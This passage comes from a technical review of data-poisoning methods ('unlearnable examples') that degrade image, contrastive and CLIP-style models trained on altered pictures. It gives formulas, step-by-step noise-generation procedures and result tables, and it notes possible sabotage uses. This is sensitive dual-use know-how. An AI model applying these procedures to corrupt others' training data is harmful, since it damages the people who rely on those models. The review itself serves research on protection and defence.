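6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, for 50 passes through the data on most datasets, then start again with the next cluster.

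The last cluster moves towards the first, which closes the loop. For each cluster, the attacker solves

$$\theta_i=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{x\in C_i} d\big(f_s(x+G(\sigma;\theta)),\,\mu_{i+1}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert G(\sigma;\theta)\rVert_\infty\le \tfrac{16}{255},$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate, $G$ is the generator with weights $\theta$, and $d$ is a distance. The formula contains no labels. The budget is twice the usual 8/255, about 6% of the brightness range, so the noise is also easier to see.

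A shared pattern can move a cluster more easily than it can compress it. If the surrogate were linear, the pattern would add the same vector $v$ to the features of every picture in the cluster. With squared distances and no limit on the noise, the best choice would be $v=\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i$, and the remaining loss would be

$$\sum_{x\in C_i}\lVert f_s(x)-\mu_i\rVert^2 ,$$

which is exactly the spread that the cluster had before. The pictures would keep their positions relative to each other, only in a different place. Real networks aren't linear, so the noise can compress a cluster to some extent, but differences between its pictures may well survive for a victim to learn.

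A second version, UC-CLIP, uses CLIP as the surrogate model. CLIP was trained on more than 400 million picture-caption pairs to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The team expected it to recognize a wider range of things than an ImageNet classifier and to be less tied to a fixed list of classes.

### Results with unknown labels

The team trained new classifiers on six altered datasets, using each dataset's own labels and ordinary cropping and flipping. They compared UC with five label-based methods: error-minimizing noise, error-maximizing noise, AdvPoison, DeepConfuse and SynPer. The five methods had to use the surrogate's predicted labels, so their scores only measure how well they work without the victim's labels.

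The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as the default surrogate. Pets contains images of 37 cat and dog breeds, SUN397 of scenes, and Food of dishes. The last column is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Pets | SUN397 | Food | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.31 | 43.08 | 78.97 | 77.76 |
| Five label-based methods | 50.86–54.70 | 34.41–38.51 | 73.13–75.47 | 55.12–74.69 |
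| UC | 12.21 | 20.38 | 55.29 | 54.80 |
| UC-CLIP | 4.69 | 3.89 | 19.07 | 39.78 |

On Pets, UC-CLIP brought accuracy close to the 2.7% expected from guessing. It was much weaker on the ImageNet pictures, where the classifier still classified about two in five correctly. UC without CLIP hardly beat DeepConfuse there.

UC-CLIP beat the label-based methods in all 18 combinations of dataset and network. Plain UC lost in two, although the team writes that both versions beat those methods consistently. DeepConfuse reduced the accuracy of a RegNetX network on the ImageNet pictures to 49.88%, while UC reduced it only to 56.10%. AdvPoison did slightly better than UC with an EfficientNet on photographs of flowers.

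The team also uploaded altered photographs of cars to two commercial training services, Microsoft Azure and Baidu PaddlePaddle, without knowing what networks or settings they use. On PaddlePaddle, accuracy fell from 83.74% to 30.96% with UC and to 11.49% with the best version of UC-CLIP, compared with 41.88% or more for the label-based methods. The effect was smaller on Azure, where accuracy fell from 48.45% to 36.40% with UC, only three points lower than with DeepConfuse, and to 22.47% with the best version of UC-CLIP. The team chose the fastest training option on both services, which may explain why accuracy on Azure was low even with clean photographs.

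Few attacks of this kind have been tested outside the laboratory. In their survey of protective noise, Zhang and colleagues list UC as the only method aimed at classifiers that was tested on systems its designers did not control. The survey shares two authors with UC, but it also classes UC as "non-adaptive", which describes the tests fairly. They include ordinary augmentations, of which blurring helped the victim most but raised accuracy on Pets to only 24.26%. They do not include a victim who knew about the attack and trained accordingly.

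The remaining experiments used Pets. In one, the victim clustered the breed names with a language model to merge the 37 breeds into fewer classes, down to 5. Accuracy stayed close to guessing throughout. In another, the team varied the number of clusters in the attack from 5 to 40. The attack worked about equally well from 10 clusters upwards, though slightly better with larger numbers, and even with 5 it beat the label-based methods. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess how many classes the victim will use.

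UC also did some damage to SimCLR, which learns without labels. It did more than the label-based methods, but the team claims protection only "to certain extent". The InfoNCE loss may explain this limit. All the pictures in a cluster carry the same pattern, so with 256 negatives and ten equal clusters, the pattern only narrows the search for a picture's partner from 257 candidates to about 27. The encoder still has to use the content of the pictures to choose among those.

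### Moving a cluster or tagging it

The noise could mislead a classifier in two ways. It could act as a tag that identifies each picture's cluster, so that the classifier learns the tag and ignores the picture. Or it could make pictures from cluster 1 resemble those from cluster 2, as the loss is designed to do, so that the classifier learns to give cluster 1's labels to pictures that look like cluster 2.

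The team trained a classifier on the altered Pets data. Its training accuracy rose to 100%, but its accuracy on clean test pictures barely improved. On test pictures with the noise added, it scored over 60%, about what a normal classifier scores on clean pictures.

The last figure shows that the noise does not act only as a tag. A classifier that used only the noise could give at most ten different answers, one for each pattern, so it could get at most 10 of the 37 breeds right. If the breeds are about equally common, its accuracy would be at most 27%. The classifier scored more than twice that on pictures it had never seen, so it must have learned something about how the breeds look. The team concludes that the noise has concealed the real data distribution. That seems too strong, because the classifier did learn to recognize breeds, though only in pictures that carry the noise.

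The pattern could still serve as a partial tag. The classifier could use it to identify a picture's cluster, then use the picture's content to choose among the few breeds in that cluster. A clean picture has no pattern, so the classifier would lack one of the two cues it relies on.

If the noise mainly moves clusters, the classifier's mistakes on clean pictures should follow the loop. It should mistake pictures from cluster 2 for breeds from cluster 1, and pictures from cluster 3 for breeds from cluster 2. If the noise acts as a tag instead, the mistakes would not follow this order. Counting which wrong breeds the classifier picks could distinguish the two explanations, but overall accuracy can't. Another useful control would give each cluster a random pattern and measure how much of the damage remains.

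SynPer comes closest to such a control, because it builds patterns that are easy to tell apart without trying to make one group of pictures resemble another. It left accuracy on Pets at 52.60%, against 12.21% for UC. This suggests that making one group resemble another matters, but SynPer also assigned its patterns by predicted ImageNet class instead of by cluster, so the comparison changes two things at once. The slides for *Unlearnable Clusters* allow for both mechanisms, describing shared noise as able to "overwrite" the content of a picture and also to work "independently" of it.

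The 60% figure suggests a weakness in using this noise to protect photographs. If a platform adds it to every picture it hosts, a scraper who trains on those pictures gets a model that fails on ordinary photographs but may work quite well on other pictures from the same platform, because they carry the noise too.

### What the attack depends on

The attacker needs no labels for their own pictures, but the surrogate was trained on other people's labels, in the case of an ImageNet classifier, or captions, in the case of CLIP. A model trained on either learns to group pictures by the categories that people commonly name. This is probably a large part of why the clusters are related to the victim's classes, as they must be for the noise to mislead a classifier. The choice of surrogate also makes a great difference. On Food, replacing the ImageNet network with CLIP reduced the victim's accuracy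 from 55.29% to 19.07%. A surrogate trained on pictures alone, such as DINOv3, would be a better test of whether the attack works without any human labelling.

In the main experiments, the attacker altered every training picture. The team also tried altering all the pictures in some Pets classes and leaving the other classes clean. The altered classes contributed almost nothing to the classifier's accuracy, and the team concludes that the technique protects only people who use it. The clean classes remained as useful as before, which limits the technique's use for sabotage.

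The test conditions also favor the owner, because no class contained both clean and altered pictures. On a large platform, a classifier can learn what a spaniel looks like from other people's clean photographs. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which studies noise designed with linear classifiers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls sharply only when the attacker has altered more than 80% of the pictures. A theorem in the same paper supports the view that altered pictures don't interfere with learning from clean ones.

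That may depend on the noise. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes noise designed to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the data. A model trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 scored 91.16%, and adding altered pictures reduced this to 69.68%. So training on altered pictures can produce a worse model than discarding them. The UC experiments show no sign of this effect.

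### One generator for any picture

UC has to cluster a complete collection and train a separate generator for every cluster. This is manageable for an archive, but a platform that receives new photographs all day would have to keep repeating the work. In *One for All*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the set of generators with a single one, 14A, that makes noise for any picture without retraining. They also object that k-means results depend on the starting centres and the number of clusters. The UC experiments answer the objection about the number of clusters for Pets, but not the one about starting centres.

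14A has no clusters. The generator $G$ receives a picture $x$ together with its CLIP vector $E_I(x)$, and produces noise for that picture alone:

$$x'=x+G\big(E_I(x),\,x\big).$$

CLIP can also turn a piece of text into a vector, $E_T$. During training, the attacker compares the altered picture with many text concepts and picks out the least similar one, $\hat t$, and the $k$ most similar ones, $t_1,\dots,t_k$. The generator then learns to minimize

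$$d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\hat t)\big)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(t_j)\big).$$

Here $d$ has to be a distance, which grows as two vectors move apart, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The noise moves a photograph of a dog away from "dog" and similar concepts, and towards the concept least like it according to CLIP. Chen and colleagues used $k=5$. Similar pictures have similar CLIP vectors and often have the same opposite concept, so the noise probably still follows groups in the data, although the attacker never defines those groups.

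Chen and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and then applied it to five other datasets. To simulate a victim with different labels, they merged each dataset's classes into 20 groups by clustering the class names with CLIP. The table shows ResNet-18's clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Noise | Pets | Flowers | Cars | Food | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.16 | 75.67 | 56.95 | 62.96 | 56.14 |
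| Contrastive Poisoning | 23.54 | 55.86 | 20.68 | 33.60 | 39.70 |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 23.27 | 53.30 | 20.14 | 33.01 | 39.63 |
| UC | 19.51 | 62.34 | 19.98 | 43.67 | 41.55 |
| 14A | 7.24 | 29.58 | 19.21 | 19.19 | 28.74 |

14A did best on all five datasets, though only narrowly on Cars. UC looks far weaker than in its original tests, and on three of the five it did worse than Contrastive Poisoning, which was designed for victims who train without labels. But UC was designed to be used with new noise made for each dataset, and its original tests allowed twice the budget. Chen and colleagues instead made the noise on ImageNet and used CLIP to match each new picture to a cluster. The table is therefore good evidence about which noise carries over to new data, but little evidence about which attack is stronger when the attacker has the whole dataset.

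The relabelling may also favour 14A, because CLIP supplied both the victim's new classes and the concepts for the attacker's training. The UC team avoided this problem by relabelling with a different model. But both teams only merged existing classes with similar names. Neither tried labels that don't depend on the kind of object, such as whether a pet is indoors or outdoors. Such labels would be a harder test of the claim that the noise works whatever the victim wants to learn.

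14A is less universal than its full name, "One for All", implies. With a MobileNetV2 network, it left accuracy on Cars at 25.32%, while UC reduced it to 7.98%. Chen and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains relatively few cars and that the pictures had to be resized. Resizing is a bigger problem for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because their pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the generator takes images 224 pixels wide. Accuracy on these datasets still fell by 58.5% and 70.1% of its clean value, but Contrastive Poisoning and *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* were more effective. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that the noise is also much less effective when the victim starts from a pretrained network.

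### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Later work tries to cover more of what a victim might do, often by using more labels to design the noise. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, also train one generator for all pictures, but on a labelled dataset. One part of their loss resembles InfoNCE, except that it matches noise with class labels instead of matching two views of a picture:

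$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{S_{i,y_i}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{S_{i,k}}}.$$

Here $S_{i,k}$ is the similarity between the noise for picture $i$ and class $k$, $y_i$ is the picture's own class, $B$ is the number of pictures in a batch and $K$ is the number of classes. This makes the noise depend less on what a picture looks like. Training also includes artificially distorted pictures, to prepare the generator for unfamiliar styles. Li and colleagues report accuracy at the level of guessing on several datasets of small pictures, including some with classes that the generator had never seen. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the victim's labels, but does need labels to build the generator.

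*T2UE* (2025) uses a generator that makes noise from a text description alone, so owners can protect a private photograph without giving it to whoever runs the generator. The noise targets models that learn from pictures and captions together, such as CLIP.

A victim might also train a model for a task other than classification. The UC team left this case for future work, and Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*. They train a noise generator against models for several tasks, and at each step they test the noise on a task not used in that step. A generator trained only on outlining objects reduced scene recognition accuracy from 71.0% to 45.2%, while three earlier methods left it between 68% and 70%. The training tasks need annotated pictures, so this attack too relies on more human labelling than UC does.

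*MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. It alters the items' features but not the links, so that one release of the data resists three uses: classifying items, classifying whole graphs and predicting missing links. The attacker has to choose these uses in advance and have labels for each.

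## Noise that defeats contrastive learning

A pattern shared by a whole cluster does limited damage to contrastive learning, because an encoder cannot use it to tell the pictures in that cluster apart. Contrastive Poisoning, which He and colleagues presented at ICLR 2023, was the first indiscriminate attack designed to target contrastive learning. Its sample-wise version gives each picture its own pattern and, unlike the class-wise version, needs no labels.

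### Training the encoder and the noise together

The attacker wants the victim's linear probe to fail on clean pictures. This means choosing the noise $\delta$, within the budget, to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(g_p\circ f_p;\mathcal{D}_e),$$

where $f_p$ is the victim's encoder, $g_p$ is the probe and $\mathcal{D}_e$ is a labelled clean dataset. Both $f_p$ and $g_p$ depend on the noise, because the victim trains them after the attacker has altered the pictures. Solving this directly is hopeless. To score a single choice of noise, the attacker would have to train a complete encoder, which takes hours, and then start again after every small change. The attacker would also need the labels in $\mathcal{D}_e$.

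Contrastive Poisoning solves an easier problem that leaves out the probe and its labels. It adjusts both a surrogate encoder and the noise to lower the contrastive loss on the poisoned pictures. Like error-minimizing noise, this noise is meant to give an encoder a way to lower the loss early, so that the encoder learns little about what the pictures show.

Replacing the original problem with the easier one works only if the noise is easier to learn than the pictures' content, which has to be tested by experiment. Mathematics alone does not justify the replacement, because an encoder trained on clean pictures also reaches a low contrastive loss, and its features are good.

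The attacker alternates between the encoder and the noise. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Start with an untrained encoder and a noise pattern for every picture.
2. Draw a batch of pictures, add their current noise, make two views of each, and update the encoder to lower the contrastive loss. Do this for 100 batches.
3. Hold the encoder fixed and draw another batch. For each picture, compute how the loss would respond to a change in its noise. Move every noise value by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any value beyond 8/255. Take five such steps per batch, for 100 batches.
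4. Return to step 2. After 600 rounds, add the final noise to the pictures and release them.

A single step on the noise is

$$\delta_i\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_i-\eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}})\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts the noise back to the budget. If the batches hold 512 pictures, as in the victim's training, each picture's noise goes through about 3,000 such steps.

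For class-wise noise, the attacker adds up the gradients of all pictures in the batch that share a class and takes one step to update their common pattern. The algorithm uses labels only to compute this sum. The attacker also alternates more often, after 20 batches instead of 100, because many pictures update the same pattern at once and He and colleagues wanted to keep it from fitting the encoder too closely at one point in training.

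The attack takes a lot of computation. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 8 to 12 hours on four graphics processors, and the victim's training took 8 to 10 hours. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, making the noise took 20 to 30 hours and training took 15 to 20. An attacker with a collection of billions of pictures would need a similar amount of computation to the victim.

### Following the noise through both views

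Supervised training usually alters images only mildly, and some earlier attacks ignored these alterations. Contrastive learning crops and recolours images heavily, so noise that works on the original image may not survive in the altered copies.

Conversion to greyscale can nearly cancel the noise, because it replaces the red, green and blue values of a pixel with the weighted sum $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. If the noise raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4, the greyscale value changes by only 0.04 of a step. An attacker who optimized the noise on colour pictures would not notice this problem.

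The attacker can solve this by computing the gradient through the augmentation. For a view $t(x+\delta)$, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, since all the usual augmentations are differentiable. A brightness change by a factor $r$ multiplies the gradient by $r$. A crop passes the gradient to the pixels it keeps and gives the others zero. Because the augmentations are random, optimizing over thousands of steps tends to produce noise that remains effective under most of them.

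MoCo and BYOL raise another difficulty, since they pass one view through the main encoder and the other through the momentum encoder. Call the views $v_1=t_1(x+\delta)$ and $v_2=t_2(x+\delta)$. The same noise is in both, so the full gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}=\Big(\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L}+\Big(\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{v_2}\mathcal{L}.$$

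Ordinary training code computes no gradient through the momentum encoder, because a moving average updates that encoder's weights. An attacker who reuses this code loses the term for $v_2$ and adjusts the noise as if it had no effect on the momentum encoder's output.

Restoring the missing term made the noise much more effective. When sample-wise noise was generated with MoCo and the victim also used MoCo, the victim's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 55.1%. When both used BYOL, it fell from 79.9% to 59.6%. With class-wise noise, restoring the term lowered accuracy by about 10 points in each case.

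### Damage across methods, networks and datasets

The attacker may not know which contrastive method the victim uses, so He et al. generated noise with each of three methods and tested each version against all three. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The noise changed each pixel value in every picture by at most 8/255, and both attacker and victim used a ResNet-18 network.

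| Noise | SimCLR victim | MoCo victim | BYOL victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Sample-wise, made on SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Sample-wise, made on MoCo | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| Sample-wise, made on BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| Class-wise, made on SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Class-wise, made on MoCo | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Class-wise, made on BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

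The most damaging noise transfers worst to other contrastive learning methods. Sample-wise noise made on SimCLR halves the accuracy of a victim trained with SimCLR, but takes only about 7 to 10 points off victims trained with the other two methods. Class-wise noise does roughly equal damage to all three, perhaps because the patterns made on each method look like similar chessboards.

Class-wise noise transfers better but needs labels, which He and colleagues count as a limitation. In the worst case for the attacker, though, labels lower accuracy by only about 3 points. The highest accuracy in each row is 61.8% for class-wise noise made on BYOL and 65.1% for sample-wise noise made on BYOL. An attacker without labels might also give each k-means cluster its own pattern, but He and colleagues did not test this.

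On CIFAR-100, the strongest noise reduced SimCLR's accuracy from 63.6% to 19.9%, MoCo's from 65.2% to 21.8% and BYOL's from 65.3% to 39.2%. On the ImageNet subset, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 48.2%. He and colleagues conclude that a momentum encoder makes a victim more robust, because the noise has to make the views agree through two different networks. The CIFAR-10 results and BYOL's results fit that explanation, but on CIFAR-100 MoCo lost about as much accuracy as SimCLR, which has no momentum encoder.

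The victim's choice of network mattered less. Sample-wise noise made with ResNet-18 and SimCLR reduced the accuracy of four other networks to between 35.1% and 49.1%. VGG-19, an older design, was less accurate than ResNet-18. However, all five networks are convolutional, while many recent image models, including DINOv3, are transformers.

Victims often train an encoder on one dataset and use it on another, so He and colleagues also fitted probes on clean pictures from other datasets. An encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 scored 16.7% on CIFAR-100, against 47.2% without poisoning. On STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes, it scored 43.1% instead of 78.2%. Encoders trained on the poisoned ImageNet subset lost about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on STL-10. The probes could not recover the lost accuracy even though they were trained on clean, labelled examples from the dataset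 being tested, so the damage must lie in the encoder's features.

### Why alignment looks solved when it is not

A linear classifier can sort the noise in ordinary unlearnable examples by class without seeing the pictures. When He et al. ran the same test on noise aimed at SimCLR, the classifier could not sort it. This noise instead gives the encoder a shortcut for matching two views of the same picture. During training, the alignment loss on poisoned pictures drops to nearly zero, as it would if the encoder had learned to recognize a dog from two different crops, but the loss on clean pictures stays high. The cosine distance between two views of a poisoned picture ends up close to 0, while the distance between two views of a clean picture can be as high as 1, which means that their feature vectors are at right angles.

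The same reasoning suggests why class-wise noise is weaker against SimCLR. In the earlier example with 256 negatives and a temperature of 0.5, an encoder that uses only sample-wise noise can reach an InfoNCE loss of about 3.57. With class-wise noise and ten equally common classes, a tenth of the negatives carry the same pattern as the true partner. If the encoder maps the ten patterns to directions at right angles to each other, the loss is about 4.06, and the encoder can lower it further only by using the content of the pictures.

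BYOL doesn't use negative pairs, so ten noise patterns, one for each CIFAR-10 class, can lower its loss as much as 50,000 patterns, one for each training image. This may be why class-wise noise did more damage than sample-wise noise to BYOL but not to the other two methods, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Contrastive Poisoning attacks cluster structure indirectly. Unlike *Unlearnable Clusters*, it never computes a group or pushes a picture towards a target. An encoder that matches views by noise makes little use of the shared details, such as ears, that normally bring photographs of dogs together. Clean pictures also lack the noise, so the groups do not form.

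For 16 attacks on SimCLR, Wang and colleagues subtracted the alignment and uniformity losses on poisoned pictures from those on clean ones. Contrastive Poisoning had an alignment gap of 0.55. This means that the cosine between two views of the same picture was on average 0.275 lower for clean pictures, since the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. The uniformity gap was 0.87, so the features of clean pictures were also more bunched together than those of poisoned ones. Error-minimizing noise, which hardly affects SimCLR, had an alignment gap of 0.05 and a uniformity gap of 0.03.

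Across the 16 attacks, larger gaps were associated with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.82 for alignment and −0.88 for uniformity. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between attacks that work and attacks that don't. One version of adversarial poisoning, which adds noise that a trained classifier mistakes for a different class, had an alignment gap of only 0.17 but reduced accuracy to 41.5%. Four attacks with gaps of 0.11 or 0.12 left accuracy above 86%. Attacks can therefore ruin contrastive learning by making alignment fail, but they can probably do so in other ways too.

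The two teams also disagree about how well adversarial poisoning works. He and colleagues report 81.5% accuracy for a SimCLR victim and call such attacks mostly ineffective, while Wang and colleagues report 48.4% and 41.5% for the attack's two versions. The results differ because He and colleagues fit the probe on clean pictures and Wang and colleagues fit it on poisoned ones. Adversarial poisoning seems to leave useful features in place but to shift poisoned pictures away from clean ones, so a probe fitted on clean pictures recovers accuracy. Under Contrastive Poisoning, accuracy is 44.9% by one method and 38.7% by the other, so the damage hardly depends on where the probe gets its examples.

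### When only some of the pictures carry noise

So far every training picture has carried noise, but a scraper who gathers pictures from many sources will also have clean ones. He et al. trained SimCLR on mixtures of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and, for comparison, on the clean pictures alone.

| Share poisoned | Clean pictures alone | With sample-wise noise added | With class-wise noise added |
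|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| 90% | 70.6 | 59.1 | 76.5 |
| 80% | 78.6 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| 50% | 85.2 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| 10% | 89.2 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| 5% | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

When 90% of the pictures have sample-wise noise, the victim's model reaches 59.1% accuracy. Training on only the clean 10% gives 70.6%, so including the poisoned pictures lowers accuracy, which is useful to a saboteur.

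The harm shrinks quickly as the poisoned share falls. With half the pictures poisoned, accuracy is 83.7%, about 8 points below that of an encoder trained on the full clean dataset. Most of that loss comes from having half as many clean pictures, and the noise itself lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. When 20% or less of the pictures are poisoned, the noise makes no clear difference. He et al. regard the gradual decline as an advantage because the attacker can control the damage by choosing the share to poison, but this would be of little benefit to an attacker who controls only a fifth of the data.

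Pictures with class-wise noise, by contrast, improve the encoder at every share of the data, by 5.9 points when they make up 90% of it. They are poor training material, since 50,000 of them produce a slightly worse encoder than 5,000 clean pictures do, but a scraper who already has the clean pictures still gains by adding the noisy ones. This agrees with the InfoNCE calculation, in which the encoder must still use some of the image content when the noise is class-wise.

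Sample-wise noise is thus the better choice for someone who wants to keep their pictures from being useful, even though it needs no labels. Pictures with this noise did not raise accuracy by more than 0.2 points at any share. The small differences deserve little weight, though. Removing 5% of the clean pictures seems to lower accuracy by 2.3 points, from 91.8% to 89.5%, while removing another 15% lowers it by only 1.6 points, which suggests that individual runs vary or that the training settings differed.

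These figures are also for a victim who trains on the images without preprocessing them. Deleting random pixels and reconstructing them with matrix completion undoes most of the damage.

### Pictures with captions

CLIP and similar models use a contrastive loss too, but the partner of a picture is its caption. With an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$, the loss for $N$ pairs of pictures $I_i$ and captions $T_i$ is

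$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f_I(I_i)^{\top}f_T(T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f_I(I_i)^{\top}f_T(T_j)/\tau}},$$

plus the same expression with pictures and captions swapped.

Pairing images with captions removes the shortcut that Contrastive Poisoning relies on. In SimCLR, the two views of an image contain the same noise, but with captions the noise in an image has to match something in the text. Captions vary much more than class labels, and Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* that this makes the connection between noise and caption hard to learn.

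Their attack, MEM, therefore both adds noise of up to 8/255 to the picture and puts three or five trigger words in front of the caption. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate CLIP model, adjusting the noise, and replacing trigger words with others that lower the loss. While adjusting the noise, the attacker shuffles the captions within a batch but keeps each picture with its own trigger words. The noise then has to match the trigger, because the rest of the caption belongs to another picture.

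Liu and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch and tested whether the models could find the right caption for a clean picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which a correct caption was among the model's top ten.

| Training data | Flickr8K | Flickr30K | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.7 | 46.5 | 65.1 |
| Error-minimizing image noise, captions unchanged | 13.8 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
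| MEM, three trigger words | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Random guessing | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The trigger words help most on the smallest dataset. On MS-COCO, which has over 80,000 training pictures, image noise alone does equally well by this measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that captions in a larger dataset lie closer together in feature space, which makes them easier to match with noise. If so, triggers might matter less for the huge collections that companies use, but nobody has run that test at such a scale.

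Triggers are also easy to spot. One caption in the MS-COCO experiment begins "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs". Liu and colleagues made a version with more natural openings, such as "There he saw", but it was somewhat weaker.

*T2UE* tested MEM's image noise without the triggers. On Flickr30K, the model found the right caption for 47.6% of pictures, compared with 49.3% for a model trained on clean data, so the noise alone gave almost no protection. Ordinary error-minimizing noise, which the attacker fits to the real captions, reduced the figure to 5.5% in the same test. The shuffling probably explains the difference, since it trains MEM's noise to match words that are no longer there.

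The *T2UE* generator needs only the caption. While it trains, a fixed CLIP model scores each altered picture against its caption, and the generator learns to lower the contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\theta_G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}\big(f_I(I+\delta),\,f_T(T)\big)\Big],\qquad \delta=G\big(f_T(T),z;\theta_G\big).$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $\theta_G$ its weights and $z$ a random input. Training the generator produces noise that an image encoder embeds close to the caption, so a CLIP model trained on the noisy images can match a caption to the noise instead of the picture.

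On Flickr30K this reduced caption retrieval from 49.3% to 18.2%. Keeping the picture private makes the protection weaker, since error-minimizing noise was stronger in five of the six retrieval tests. *T2UE* also reports an experiment in which another model rewrote the captions, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that the noise still works when the wording changes. On Flickr8K, the model trained on clean pictures found the right caption only 5.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the one trained on altered pictures.

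Many companies now fine-tune finished models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on photographs of 200 celebrities with invented names, and measured how often the right match was in the top ten. MEM reduced this rate from 80.7% to 6.7% for a ResNet-50 model, the same type as the attacker's surrogate. For a vision transformer, the rate fell only from 94.0% to 93.3%, although the same kind of noise had worked on that transformer when it was trained from scratch.

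Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in writing, seem even harder to stop from learning. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) combined image noise with trigger text and adjusted both to draw the model's attention. They fine-tuned five models on the protected data, none of which they had used to design the noise. Accuracy was generally less than 9 points lower than after fine-tuning on clean data. Llama 3.2 correctly answered 14.5% of questions about text in photographs before fine-tuning, 82.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples and 76.0% after fine-tuning on protected ones. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected form of an answer, but the protected data clearly remained useful. Image noise alone even raised the same model's accuracy on questions about everyday scenes from 56.6% to 61.4%.

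*The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) gives a small share of the pictures wrong but natural-sounding captions, without changing the pixels, so that a vision-language model confuses one person with another. A caption works much like a label in such training, so this method is closer to label flipping than to faint noise.

### Masked pictures and self-distillation

Attackers have given much less attention to two other ways of learning without labels. Zhang and colleagues' survey of protective noise lists nearly 50 methods for making data unlearnable, and none targets either kind of learning.

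Masked-image training hides part of a picture and has the model fill it in. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}(F)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}'_i}\big\lVert [X_i]_p-[F(M(X_i))]_p\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $M(X_i)$ is picture $X_i$ with some patches blanked out, $F$ is the model, and $\mathcal{P}'_i$ is the set of patches on which the loss scores the model. In MAE, a well-known method of this kind, these are the hidden patches.

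A model that predicts hidden patches from visible ones has no two views to match, so the alignment shortcut does not apply. Faint noise that is unrelated to the picture also cannot satisfy the loss by being predictable, because it accounts for too little of the error. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 has a square of about 0.001. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the picture itself contributes about 60 times as much squared error. An attacker would need noise in the visible patches that encodes what the hidden ones show, which may be possible but is much harder to design.

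Self-distillation, the method behind the DINO models, looks more exposed. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that sees a different view, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a version for speech, in which both networks hear segments of the same recording with different noise and echo. Self-distillation closely resembles BYOL, so noise that survives in both views could offer the same shortcut. The closest available evidence is BYOL's fall from 92.2% to 56.9%.

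As part of a defence, the speech project trains DINO, a self-distillation method, on a poisoned set of spoken commands and then clusters the resulting features, assuming they remain informative. That assumption may hold for poisons aimed at a speech classifier, because they exploit labels, which DINO never uses. It would be less likely to hold if an attacker designed noise for DINO itself.

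## Altering a small part of an unlabeled dataset

Someone who posts altered pictures on the web will usually control only a tiny share of any dataset that a company collects. Faint noise does little at that scale. Contrastive Poisoning hardly lowered accuracy when it covered a tenth of the pictures. But a few dozen or a few hundred examples can change how a model treats particular inputs if they cause the model to wrongly group those inputs with other examples. Accuracy on everything else stays about the same, so the routine checks that reveal indiscriminate poisoning don't detect this kind of attack. In graphs, however, changing a few hundred links can lower the quality of the features in general.

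### Carrying a wrong label across a gap

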